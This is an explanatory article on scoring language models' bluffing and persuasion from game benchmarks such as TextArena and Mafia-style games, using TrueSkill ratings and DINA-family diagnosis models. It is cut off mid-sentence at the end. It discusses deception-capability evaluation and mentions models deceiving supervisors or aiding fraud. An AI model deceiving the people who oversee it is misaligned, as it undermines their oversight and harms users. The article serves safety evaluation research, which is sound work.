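# Inferring deception and persuasion skills of language models from game results

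## How game results become a score for bluffing or persuasion

A game benchmark is a set of games that language models play against one another, and sometimes against people, so that researchers can compare the models. The games include chess, tic-tac-toe, poker, auctions, negotiations and social deduction games such as Mafia and Werewolf, where a few players hide their role from everybody else. For some benchmarks, the designers also list the skills each game needs and use the results to compute a separate score for each skill. Bluffing and persuasion are two of these skills. They interest people who study the risks of AI because a model that is very good at deceiving or persuading could help run a fraud or mislead the people who supervise it.

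A safety evaluator may use a model's bluffing score on such a leaderboard to judge whether the model can deceive people. Some game benchmarks are meant to support similar judgments. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf as a way for Google DeepMind to test whether a model detects manipulation and to probe the model's own capacity for deception away from real users. *Hoodwinked* (2023) describes a text game modelled on Mafia and Among Us, in which one player is a killer and the survivors discuss the murders and vote on whom to banish. More advanced models were the more effective killers in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons, which the paper takes as a sign that they may be better at deceiving the others during the discussion. This inference may well be right, but a table of wins can't show whether the models won by deceiving the others.

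### What the words mean

To bluff is to act as if one's position were stronger than it is, as when a poker player with a worthless hand bets as though she held aces. To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. For example, a seller winds back a car's odometer, and the buyer believes the car is nearly new. To persuade is to change what someone believes or does through communication. This can be honest, as when a doctor talks a patient into giving up smoking.

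A poker player can bluff well without giving her opponent a false belief about how she plays. Suppose she bets the size of the pot, and one in three of these bets is a bluff. Her opponent must pay one pot to call. He wins two pots (the original one and her bet) a third of the time and loses one pot the other two thirds, so on average calling gains him nothing. Even if he knows her bluffing rate exactly, he has no profitable response.

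Bluffing and persuasion are *latent* skills, meaning that researchers can't observe them directly and have to infer them from behaviour. In educational testing, the table that links skills to tasks is called a *Q-matrix*. It has a row for each task and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the task requires the skill and a 0 where it does not. A *rating*, such as the Elo rating in chess, is a number for playing strength that a statistical model fits to wins and losses, and it has meaning only relative to the opponents played. A *skill score* is a number for one named skill, computed from the results on the tasks tagged with that skill.

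A score for bluffing or persuasion needs *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. For that paper, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Where articles defined what they were measuring, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. Low standards are therefore common across language-model benchmarks, not just those based on games.

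By the classic standard, measures of the same skill should agree with each other (*convergent* evidence) and agree less with measures of other skills (*discriminant* evidence). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the second requirement with mathematics. If results on one mathematics benchmark correlate with results on another no more strongly than with results on a history quiz, it is hard to argue that either benchmark measures mathematics in particular. Similarly, if poker results correlate with Liar's Dice results no more strongly than with chess results, it is hard to argue that either poker or Liar's Dice measures bluffing in particular.

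For safety, it matters whether a score reflects a model's *capability*, which is what it can do when it tries, or its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do unprompted. The rules of Mafia require some players to lie, so lying well there demonstrates some capability but shows very little about whether the model would lie to a user who asked for help. A model that declines to lie even in a game will score low as a Mafia player, and an evaluator could mistake this for inability when the model may lie well under a prompt that removes its reluctance.

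### From matches to ratings

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case because it describes the whole process from match to skill score. It introduced an open collection of text games, 57 at first and 74 by the time of publication, in which anyone could enter a model online. The paper reported 283 models, 64 of them hosted by the platform itself. Human visitors could also play, and the leaderboard pools all of them into a single entry called "Humanity".

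Ratings on TextArena come from TrueSkill, a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, developed at Microsoft to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill represents each player's strength by a bell curve with a mean μ, the best current guess, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty about that guess. Every newcomer starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. In any one match a player performs somewhat above or below her true strength, with a standard deviation β that is 25/6 by default, and the better performance wins. If the true strengths of two players are s₁ and s₂, the first one wins with probability

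$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A lead of β, a little over four points, gives about a 76% chance of winning, a figure that also appears in the documentation of the TrueSkill software package. After the match the system raises its estimate of the winner and lowers its estimate of the loser. The change is large if the result was a surprise and small if it was not.

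IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* reports that the three leading models on TextArena had overall ratings of 29.6, 28.1 and 27.5 in July 2025. If these were ratings in one two-player game, the first model would beat the third about 64% of the time.

TrueSkill uses only the order of finish, so a Mafia player who wins with a brilliant false alibi gets the same credit as one who wins because the villagers banished each other at random. That suits its original purpose, since it was designed to balance matches on a games console. But when the rating is used as a score for bluffing or persuasion, it also reflects several things besides that skill.

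A model's bluffing or persuasion score depends partly on how well it handles the game's format. Guertler and colleagues note that results depend on whether a model understands the rules, and that some reasoning models reveal their cards or roles mid-game. A model that reveals its hand will do badly at poker, and its bluffing score will fall even if it could bluff well in conversation. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, a later analysis of TextArena data, covers 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches. It models premature endings, such as timeouts and repeated invalid moves, separately from wins and losses in completed games. That seems clearly better than counting a formatting error as a failed bluff.

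The role a player draws also affects its rating. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a NeurIPS 2025 competition that used TextArena games, shows nearly equal win rates across roles in Codenames, a word-association game. In Secret Mafia, however, the Mafia role won consistently more often, so a model that draws it often can gain rating points without being more skilled. A single rating for such a game also combines two abilities that an evaluator would want to measure separately, because the same model lies when it is in the Mafia and tries to catch liars when it is a villager. A model that is very good at detecting lies but bad at lying could still have a high rating.

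Luck also affects how much each game contributes to an average score. Herbrich and colleagues observed on Xbox Live that games of chance, such as UNO or a single game of backgammon, produce a narrower spread of ratings than games of skill. Suppose the better of two models wins 55% of matches in a luck-heavy card game and 90% in a game with little luck. By the formula above, the rating gap is about 0.7 points in the first game and 7.6 in the second, so in an equal-weighted average the second game counts about ten times as much in separating the two models. Short poker matches depend heavily on luck, so poker may contribute little to a bluffing score, even though it is the game most people associate with bluffing.

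### From ratings to a bluffing score

Guertler and colleagues tag each game with up to five "soft skills" from a list of ten: strategic planning, spatial thinking, pattern recognition, theory of mind (working out what others know and want), logical reasoning, memory recall, bluffing, persuasion, uncertainty estimation and adaptability. Each tag has a weight. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its scores in the games with that tag. Written out, for model *m* and skill *k*,

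$$S_{m,k} = \frac{\sum_{g} w_{g,k}\, R_{m,g}}{\sum_{g} w_{g,k}},$$

where *R* is the model's rating in game *g*, *w* is the weight of skill *k* in that game, and the sums run over the games with the tag. The description leaves open whether *R* is the mean μ or the more cautious figure μ − 3σ that Xbox Live displayed, under which every newcomer starts at zero. It also leaves open what happens when a model has never played some of the games. If the average simply skips them, two models' bluffing scores can rest on different games.

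The table below shows an example with three games from TextArena's list. In Liar's Dice, players make increasingly high claims about everyone's dice and challenge claims they doubt. In Truth and Deception, two players balance honest statements against lies. The tags are real (Liar's Dice has no persuasion tag), but the weights and ratings are invented.

| | Bluffing weight | Persuasion weight | Model A | Model B | Model C |
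|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.5 | none | 29 | 30 | 26 |
| Poker | 0.3 | 0.2 | 27 | 29 | 27 |
| Truth and Deception | 0.2 | 0.6 | 24 | 27 | 28 |
| **Bluffing score** | | | 27.4 | 29.1 | 26.7 |
| **Persuasion score** | | | 24.75 | 27.5 | 27.75 |

For model A, the bluffing score is 0.5 × 29 + 0.3 × 27 + 0.2 × 24 = 27.4, and the persuasion score is (0.2 × 27 + 0.6 × 24) / 0.8 = 24.75. The whole difference comes from A being better at Liar's Dice than at Truth and Deception, and from the choice to treat the first mainly as a test of bluffing and the second mainly as a test of persuasion. On a leaderboard, it would look like a finding that A is inherently better at bluffing than at persuading.

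The weights matter just as much. If the bluffing weights are reversed, so that Truth and Deception gets 0.5 and Liar's Dice 0.2, A's score drops to 25.9 and C's rises to 27.3. C now ranks above A as a bluffer, although neither has played another match. Checking a TextArena bluffing score therefore requires the weights, but Guertler and colleagues do not print them, and their tables show only filled and empty circles. The project's later package page, *textarena 0.7.4* (Guertler, 2025), from October 2025, does not include the weights either.

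The paper also reports no test of the tags, such as having a second group of people tag the same games or checking whether models that do well in one bluffing game do well in the others. Some entries suggest that the tags needed another check. The card game Jaipur and the Monopoly game have six tags each, although the limit is five. The dice game Pig has a memory tag in the written list but a logical-reasoning tag in the table. The blind auction has a bluffing tag in its two-player version but not in its many-player version. The negotiation game counts towards bluffing but not persuasion in its two-player version, and the reverse in its many-player version. Diplomacy, a board game notorious for broken promises, has no bluffing tag. Thirteen games have one, and the paper marks at least four of these as not yet fully implemented, so a few doubtful entries could change the score considerably.

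Most of the tags are what a sensible person would assign after reading the rules. That is probably enough for choosing a varied set of games, but it is a weak basis for claims about how well a particular model can deceive.

### Better at everything

In the table, model B has a higher rating than model A in all three games, and it also has a higher score on both skills. This is no accident of the numbers. Subtract one model's score from the other's and the result is

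$$S_{B,k} - S_{A,k} = \frac{\sum_{g} w_{g,k}\,(R_{B,g} - R_{A,g})}{\sum_{g} w_{g,k}}.$$

If B leads in every game, every term in the upper sum is positive, so the total is positive whatever the tags and positive weights. B's lead on a skill always lies between its smallest and largest leads in the games. Here B leads by 1, 2 and 3 points in the games, and by 1.7 on bluffing and 2.75 on persuasion. B would still score higher on bluffing if someone shuffled the tags at random, as long as at least one game had the bluffing tag.

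B might be better at all three games because it bluffs more convincingly, but it might also follow the rules more reliably, remember earlier rounds, or calculate odds. For example, an opponent in Liar's Dice might make a claim that is true only if at least two of five hidden dice show a five. The chance of that is about 20%, ignoring anything the claim itself reveals. A player who works this out and challenges at the right moments will win many rounds without lying, and each win will raise its bluffing score.

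New AI models are usually stronger than their predecessors across the board, so ordinary progress will look like progress in bluffing. Guertler and colleagues answer that the profile is meant for comparing models of similar overall strength, where one may be better at bluffing and another at persuasion. This is a fair use of the method and avoids the problem of general strength, but the problem of the tags remains, because a difference in profile is still only a difference between groups of games. TextArena's published chart also makes the comparison harder because it normalises each skill separately, so a model's position on the bluffing axis cannot be compared with its position on the persuasion axis.

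*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores models in Game Arena on six skill dimensions, one of which covers bluffing and deception. The scores weight results from ten games according to experts' ratings of what each game demands. The top-ranked model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reaches the upper end of all six dimensions, although it has no poker results.

### From a game result to a danger

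An evaluator takes four steps to get from "this model won a lot of games" to "this model is dangerously good at deceiving people," and each step can fail independently.

1. **From result to rating.** The rating has to reflect how well the model plays, as opposed to its luck, the roles it drew, the opponents it met or its trouble with the format. More matches and better bookkeeping can fix most of this, which makes it the easiest step to secure.

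2. **From rating to skill.** The wins in games with a bluffing tag have to come from bluffing. There is already reason for doubt here: Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us between language-model agents and found that their deception, mostly evasive wording and seldom outright lies, rarely improved their win rates. If that holds in other games, a win rate is a poor guide to deceptive skill even where the rules call for deception.

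3. **From skill in games to skill outside them.** Everyone at a poker table expects to be bluffed. The target of a fraud by e-mail usually doesn't, and has no list of legal moves to consult. The opponents in these games are also mostly other language models, which may fall for things that people would not, or see through things that people would believe. Even a score above "Humanity" on TextArena means only that the model did better than whichever visitors chose to play.

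4. **From skill to danger.** A model with a real talent for deceiving people is a threat only if it would use the talent, or if someone could make it do so, with access to victims and without safeguards that stop it. Propensity enters here. So does the honest side of persuasion, since the ability that talks a patient out of smoking is hard to separate from the one that talks a pensioner out of her savings.

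A low score is reassuring only if the same chain of inferences holds, and the chain can fail at different steps. A model may score low because it broke the format, refused to lie, or counted dice badly. None of these shows that it cannot deceive a person.

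## The DINA family: models that infer hidden skills from successes and failures

A weighted average of game results can give the same low bluffing score to a player that bluffs badly and to one that bluffs well but misjudges its opponents. Similarly, a pupil who gets a fraction problem wrong may lack any of several skills, and the total test score doesn't show which. Researchers in educational testing developed *cognitive diagnosis models* to identify the missing skills. These models use a Q-matrix and a record of successes and failures to estimate the probability that each person has each skill.

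### From fraction problems to DINA

*Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (Liu, Xu and Ying, 2018) credits Kikumi Tatsuoka with introducing the Q-matrix in 1983. Tatsuoka also collected middle-school pupils' answers to fraction subtraction problems, and researchers still try out new models on this data. To solve one of the problems, $7\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5}$, a pupil has to separate the whole number from the fraction, borrow from the whole number, and subtract one simple fraction from another. The pupil does not have to simplify the answer or turn a whole number into a fraction. If these five skills are the columns of the Q-matrix, the row for this problem has a 1 for each of the three skills it requires and a 0 for each of the other two.

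The best-known model for such a table is DINA. Macready and Dayton described an early form in 1977, and Haertel analysed it in 1989 as a way of sorting people into hidden groups, one for each combination of skills. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, presented it under its current name, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An "and" gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. Likewise, a player should succeed at a task only if it has all the required skills, though the noise allows for exceptions. The standard tutorial is de la Torre's *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (2009). More recently, *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026), a paper on tracking skills over time, used DINA partly because its structure is simple to interpret.

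### The model step by step

DINA begins with the skill profile. For player *i* and *K* skills, this is a list

$$\alpha_i = (\alpha_{i1}, \alpha_{i2}, \dots, \alpha_{iK}),$$

in which each entry is 1 if the player has the skill and 0 if it does not. Two skills allow four profiles. The ten soft skills of TextArena would allow 1,024.

The profile and the Q-matrix together determine the *ideal response*, which is what would happen without any noise:

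$$\eta_{ij} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}}.$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the Q-matrix entry for task *j* and skill *k*. If the task does not require the skill, the exponent is 0 and the factor is 1 whether or not the player has it. If the task does require the skill, the factor is 1 if the player has it and 0 if not. Lacking one required skill therefore makes the whole product 0, whatever other skills the player has. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic problems. 2 + 3 requires addition, 5 × 2 requires multiplication, and (2 + 3) × 2 requires both, so a child who can only add should solve just the first.

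Noise enters through two numbers for each task. The slip $s_j$ is the chance of failing despite having every required skill, and the guess $g_j$ is the chance of succeeding without having them all. The probability of success is then

$$P(X_{ij}=1 \mid \alpha_i) = (1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\, g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}},$$

which is $1-s_j$ for players with all the required skills and $g_j$ for everybody else. When de la Torre fitted DINA to the answers of 2,144 pupils to 15 of the fraction problems, pupils with the three skills for $7\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5}$ solved it 87% of the time. Pupils who lacked at least one of them solved it about 3% of the time.

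The last step runs backwards, from results to skills, by Bayes' rule. The evaluator starts with a *prior* probability for each profile, $p(\alpha)$, and multiplies it by the probability that a player with this profile would produce the observed results $x_i$:

$$P(\alpha \mid x_i) \propto p(\alpha) \prod_j P_j(\alpha)^{x_{ij}}\,[1-P_j(\alpha)]^{1-x_{ij}}.$$

$P_j(\alpha)$ is the success probability from the previous formula. Dividing by the total over all profiles makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a single skill is the sum of the probabilities of all profiles that include it. Multiplying across tasks is valid only if the results are independent once the profile is fixed, so that a slip on one task does not change the probability of success on the next.

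In practice the slips and guesses are unknown, so De la Torre's procedure starts from rough values and uses them to calculate the probability of each profile for each pupil. It then updates the guess for each task to the share of correct answers among pupils who probably lack a required skill, and the slip to the share of wrong answers among pupils who probably have them all. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. In 100 simulated data sets, each with 2,000 pupils, 30 tasks and five skills, the estimates on average matched the true values almost exactly.

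Game benchmarks have far fewer players than the 2,000 examinees in de la Torre's simulation. The TextArena analysis described earlier had 57 models in 30 games. In the simulation, the slip for a task requiring three skills had a standard error of about 0.03. With 57 examinees, the standard error would be about 0.18 by the usual square-root rule, nearly as large as the slip itself, which was 0.2. Language models can play each game many times, which helps, but only if DINA describes the repeated results well.

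The names "slip" and "guess" are also somewhat misleading. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slips and guesses may be the least important reason that results depart from the ideal response. Other reasons are a badly worded task, an error in the Q-matrix, or a way of solving the task that nobody listed. The fraction data seem to contain an example. De la Torre's table lists only one skill for $\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{3}{8}$, basic fraction subtraction, and the estimated slip is 0.28, the highest of the 15 problems. Pupils also had to find a common denominator, but the table has no column for that skill. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2018), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, reproduce an eight-skill table for the same test that does list it for this problem. Much of the estimated slip probably came from pupils who could not find a common denominator.

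### An example with two skills and three games

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure two skills, modelling the opponent (T) and bluffing (B). Game 1 requires only T, while games 2 and 3 require both. Every game has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, and the four skill profiles are equally likely before the results are seen. The table shows the probability of winning all three games and of losing all three under each profile.

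| Profile | Three wins | Three losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |
| B only | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 |
| T only | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 |
| Both skills | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

The equal priors cancel. After three wins, the probability that the player can bluff is (0.008 + 0.729) / 0.781, or about 0.94. After three losses, it is (0.512 + 0.001) / 1.089, or about 0.47, barely below the initial 0.50. The player probably lacks T, whose probability falls to 0.06 after the losses. A player without T loses games 2 and 3 equally often whether or not it can bluff, so its results can't show whether it has B. By contrast, a weighted average of the losing player's wins in the two bluffing games would be zero, the lowest possible score.

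A player that wins game 1 and loses the other two probably has T, so its losses in the bluffing games are real evidence against B, and the probability of B falls to 0.16. It has won one more game than the player with three losses, yet it is much less likely to be able to bluff. The weighted average would give both players zero. I think evaluators should treat these two zeros differently, because this player's zero is evidence of a weakness, while the zero of the player with three losses is close to no evidence.

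The figure of 0.47 comes almost entirely from the prior. If the evaluator had started 80% sure that the player could bluff, three losses would have left the probability at 78%. Zhang and colleagues show the same effect in the fraction data. One version of DINA classified pupils who got every problem wrong as unable to subtract numerators but able to do everything else, from finding a common denominator to borrowing. Nearly every problem required subtracting numerators, so a zero score gave almost no information about the other skills. More matches of the same three games would not help the evaluator judge whether a player without T can bluff, but a game that required only bluffing would.

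Some versions of DINA assume that skills are linked. In the *higher-order* version, which de la Torre also describes, greater general ability makes every skill more likely. This version needs only 11 numbers to describe how common the profiles of ten skills are, while the unrestricted version needs 1,023. The link also changes what can be inferred from a loss. Suppose that 40% of players have both skills, 40% have neither, 10% have only T, and 10% have only B. Three losses now lower the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.20. That may be a better forecast, but nearly all of the drop comes from the assumption that players without T usually lack B too, so it mostly reflects general weakness rather than anything specific to bluffing.

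The example also assumes that a result is more informative than it may be in practice. For a player that certainly has T, the odds of B are (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 36 times higher after a win in game 2 than after a loss. Junker and Sijtsma computed the same multiplier for a test of 417 children, who had to work out, for example, that stick A is shorter than stick C because A is shorter than B and B is shorter than C. The six skills in their table looked sensible: reasoning about length, size or weight, and holding more and more comparisons in memory. Yet apart from two tasks that no child solved, the multipliers ranged only from 0.55 to 1.85, and a value below 1 means that success is evidence against having the skill. The skills in the table predicted success poorly, even though a model with a single general ability fitted the same data well. A table of games and skills could fail in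 the same way, but fitting DINA would at least reveal the failure.

### Other rules for combining skills

DINA gives a player with four of the five required skills the same chance of success as a player with none. Other models in the family relax this rule in different ways.

DINO replaces the "and" with an "or", so any one of the listed skills is enough. Its ideal response is

$$\omega_{ij} = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-\alpha_{ik})^{q_{jk}},$$

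which is 0 only if the player lacks every listed skill. Templin and Henson introduced it in 2006 for psychological diagnosis, with pathological gambling as their example. DINO is a mirror image of DINA, as Zhang and colleagues note: exchange successes with failures, and skills with their absence, and one model turns into the other. Under DINA a loss is ambiguous, because any of the required skills may be missing. Under DINO a win is ambiguous, because any of the listed skills may have produced it.

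Between these extremes, skills can add up. Henson, Templin and Willse (2008), in *Defining a Family of Cognitive Diagnosis Models Using Log-Linear Models*, put all these rules into one formula. For a game that lists T and B, it reads

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \lambda_0 + \lambda_T\,\alpha_T + \lambda_B\,\alpha_B + \lambda_{TB}\,\alpha_T\,\alpha_B .$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of winning. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_B$ measure the effect of each skill alone, and $\lambda_{TB}$ measures the further change when a player has both. Henson and colleagues work through a case where people with neither skill have a 0.20 chance of success and people with both have a 0.90 chance, as in games 2 and 3. The table gives their weights for each rule and the probability of B in the three-game example when games 2 and 3 follow that rule.

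| Rule | Weight of T | Weight of B | Weight of both together | Chance of winning with one skill | B after three wins | B after three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0 | 0 | 3.58 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Additive | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| DINO | 3.58 | 3.58 | −3.58 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Under DINA, the three wins make it nearly certain that the player has the bluffing skill, and the three losses leave it uncertain. Under DINO, the same wins make the skill only slightly more likely than not, and the same losses almost rule it out. The player and the Q-matrix are the same in every row. Henson and colleagues note that changing the model or the Q-matrix redefines the skills at least slightly, even when their names stay the same. A benchmark that reports "bluffing" therefore needs to state its rule as well as its tags.

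G-DINA, from de la Torre's *The Generalized DINA Model Framework* (2011), is equivalent in its full form to the log-linear model and contains DINA and other common models as special cases. *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2021) notes that each skill in G-DINA usually has a zero or positive effect by itself, but interactions between skills may be negative. De la Torre's framework also includes a statistical test that compares rules task by task, so poker could follow one rule and a negotiation game another. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) applies G-DINA to a well-known physics test because DINA, which earlier work on the test had used, seemed too restrictive.

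The full G-DINA needs a success probability for every combination of required skills, which makes 32 for a game with five tags, while DINA needs only two numbers per game however many skills the game requires. If 57 language models were spread evenly over those 32 combinations, each combination would have fewer than two models. For benchmarks of the present size, the additive rule or a game with fewer tags is probably more realistic.

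### Which rule fits a poker hand or a negotiation

DINA suits fraction problems because a pupil who cannot borrow has no other way to finish the calculation. Most games give a player who lacks one skill other ways to win. A poker player who never bluffs can still make money from opponents who call too often, by folding weak hands and betting strong ones. A player who bluffs well can do as well as one who is slightly better at calculating odds. Over a whole match, one skill partly makes up for another, so the additive rule looks closer to the truth than DINA or DINO.

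The "and" rule can, however, be reasonable for a single hand. Suppose a player holds worthless cards on the last round of betting, and her opponent has a modest pair. She can win only if he folds, so she has to judge that he is willing to fold and then bet in a way that fits a strong hand. An evaluator who wants DINA's clear interpretation could therefore score chosen situations like this one and ignore who won the match. These situations also come closer to testing bluffing itself, since the player can't win them by having good cards.

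Negotiation mostly follows the additive rule too. When players divide apples and books, one may argue badly but work out that its opponent hardly wants the books, and so get a good deal by offering the apples. Another may misread what its opponent wants but persuade it to accept a poor offer. Both do well using different skills, but neither would get a deal without following the required message format. The best description is a mixture in which following the format is necessary and the other two skills add up. G-DINA and the log-linear model can express this, unlike a plain DINA row with three 1s.

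The Q-matrix usually assumes that everyone approaches a task the same way. De la Torre and Douglas, in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, extend DINA to tasks that people can solve by several strategies. In poker, patient play and aggressive play would each have their own list of skills, and anyone with all the skills on either list would be likely to succeed. Without such an extension, DINA would count every win by a patient player who doesn't bluff as a guess. A high estimated guessing rate in a game tagged with bluffing is therefore a useful warning that players can win it without bluffing.

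### What has to change for games

A fraction problem is equally hard for every pupil, whoever else takes the test, but the difficulty of a game depends on the opponent. DINA does not account for the opponent, which leads to a contradiction in a two-player game. If two players who both have T and B meet in game 2, the model gives each a 0.9 probability of winning, but if draws are impossible, these probabilities must add up to 1. The two results are also not independent, because one player's win is the other's loss.

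The simplest remedy is to make every language model play the same fixed opponents. Slip and guess then describe success against those opponents, and the evaluator can use DINA without changing the formula. A more general remedy is to model the difference between the two players, as rating systems do:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_{gk}\,(\alpha_{ik}-\alpha_{jk}),$$

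where $q_{gk}$ shows whether game *g* requires skill *k*. With the additive weight of 1.79 for bluffing, a bluffer would beat an otherwise equal non-bluffer 86% of the time and another bluffer 50% of the time. It follows that a match between two good bluffers reveals nothing about whether they can bluff. Even this formula compares like with like, and deception may need something else. What a liar in Mafia has to overcome is the villagers' ability to spot lies, so the model should set one player's lying against the other players' detection.

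A second difficulty is that DINA divides players into those who can bluff and those who can't. Rupp and Templin (2008), in *Unique Characteristics of Diagnostic Classification Models*, define these models partly by such categories. This is a fair simplification for borrowing in subtraction, but bluffing clearly comes in degrees, and with many matches the simplification makes the results seriously misleading. Suppose a player that certainly has T plays game 2 a hundred times, and the evaluator starts from even odds that it can bluff. If it wins 60 matches, DINA gives odds of about 1,200 to 1 that it can. If it wins 55, the odds are about 50,000 to 1 that it can't. The model allows only win rates of 20% and 90%, so it must assign a middling player to one group or the other, and more matches make the assignment look more certain.

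Other models allow degrees of skill. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) lets a person have each skill in part, and tests the idea on the fraction data alongside DINA and G-DINA. Junker and Sijtsma describe an older model by Embretson that keeps the "and" rule but gives each component of a task its own chance of success and multiplies these chances. A player who reads the opponent correctly 90% of the time and bluffs convincingly 60% of the time would win 54% of hands that require both. Graded skills are also more useful to a safety evaluator, because a claim about danger depends on how well a model deceives and hardly ever on whether it can deceive at all.

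Refusals and illegal moves are perhaps the most serious violation of DINA's assumptions. Leaderboards record them as ordinary losses, and DINA would treat them as slips, which it assumes occur at random. But a language model that refuses to lie will do so in one bluffing game after another. If it has both T and B, it will win game 1 and lose games 2 and 3, and DINA will estimate the probability that it can bluff at 0.16. More matches will push this estimate closer to zero, even though the model has never tried to bluff. Illegal moves distort the estimates in a similar way when a model keeps making the same formatting mistake.

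Recording refusals and illegal moves as separate outcomes deals with the failures that are visible in the logs. A model may also play on without ever bluffing, and no log entry marks this as a refusal. To account for this, the evaluator could add a column to the Q-matrix for willingness to bluff, with a 1 for games 2 and 3. If half of all players are willing, independently of their skills, the probability of B after a win and two losses rises from 0.16 to 0.37. This figure better reflects the uncertainty about why the model lost. But every game that requires bluffing also requires willingness to bluff, so the two columns are identical, and the evaluator cannot tell from wins and losses alone whether a model is unable or unwilling to bluff.

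## What theory says a table of tasks and skills can reveal

If ability to bluff and willingness to bluff have identical columns in the Q-matrix, more matches will not separate them. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data could determine its value. Identical columns prevent identifiability, but it can also fail when every column is different.

In the earlier example with two skills and three games, players that couldn't model the opponent had the same chance of any given record whether or not they could bluff. Zhang and colleagues prove that DINA can separate two profiles only if there is a task that one profile should solve and the other should not.

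### A task for each skill alone

A Q-matrix is *complete* if every skill profile predicts a different pattern of results. *Assessing the Completeness of the Q-Matrix in Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling* (Köhn and Chiu) credits *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis* (Chiu, Douglas and Li, 2009) with proving that, under the DINA model, a Q-matrix is complete if and only if each skill has at least one task that requires only that skill.

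Tasks that each require a single skill are enough to determine a model's skill profile. If one game requires only bluffing, another only persuasion, and so on for every skill, the ideal response to each game shows whether the model has that skill.

The benchmark needs games that require only one skill. Without a game that requires bluffing alone, for example, it cannot distinguish a player who can only bluff from a player who has no skills, however many bluffing games it contains. Both players should lose every game, because every game requires at least one skill other than bluffing, and neither player has any such skill.

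### Why three tasks per skill

A complete table is enough to tell the skill profiles apart if the evaluator already knows how often players slip and guess. Usually the evaluator has to estimate these rates from the same results, and then the table needs more tasks.

Suppose two games require only bluffing, half of all players can bluff, and both games have a slip probability of 0.10 and a guess probability of 0.20. Players would then win each game 55% of the time and both games 42.5% of the time. But the same percentages would appear if 60% of players could bluff, with a slip probability of about 0.16 and a guess probability of about 0.12. A third game of the same kind distinguishes the two cases, because 36.9% of players would win all three games in the first case and 35.1% in the second.

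Results from two games can't determine all five of the model's unknowns: a slip rate and a guess rate for each game, and the share of players with the skill. Two games have four possible records, but their frequencies add up to 1, so only three are independent. With three games, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

Xu and Zhang showed in 2016 that DINA's slips, guesses and profile shares are identifiable only if the table is complete and each skill is required by at least three tasks. They knew that these two conditions were not sufficient. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, added the missing condition that no two skills have the same column in the table that remains after one single-skill task per skill is removed.

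A benchmark with one pure bluffing game, one pure persuasion game and eight games that require both skills would fail this last condition, even though nine games require each skill. Gu and Xu simulated a test with this structure and 100,000 respondents. One set of estimates put the guess probabilities for the two single-skill tasks both at 0.20. Another put them at 0.32 and 0.05 and fitted the data exactly as well. The eight joint tasks only separate respondents who have both skills from everyone else. Only the two single-skill tasks can distinguish among the rest, which leaves four equations for five unknowns.

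When a table meets all three conditions, larger samples improve the estimates. In a simulation with six tasks and three skills, the mean squared error of the estimated guess probabilities fell from 0.041 with 400 respondents to 0.008 with 2,000.

Larger samples of players, however, don't settle any one player's profile. As Gu and Xu point out, that takes more tasks, including a growing number that test each skill alone. This matters for safety, where the question is usually whether a particular model can deceive. Adding fifty other models to the leaderboard makes the estimated slip and guess rates more accurate, but the model in question still has to play more games that isolate bluffing.

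### Grouping the profiles that a test can't separate

Complete tables are often impractical, since most worthwhile tasks need several skills at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose reporting only what an incomplete table can support. Their procedure lists every possible profile, works out its ideal responses, and groups profiles with the same ideal responses into an *equivalence class*. The results can show how common each class is, but not how common each profile within it is.

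For a given skill *k*, the members of a group may all have it, may all lack it, or may be mixed. If *G* stands for a group and *x* for a player's results, the probability that the player has the skill lies between

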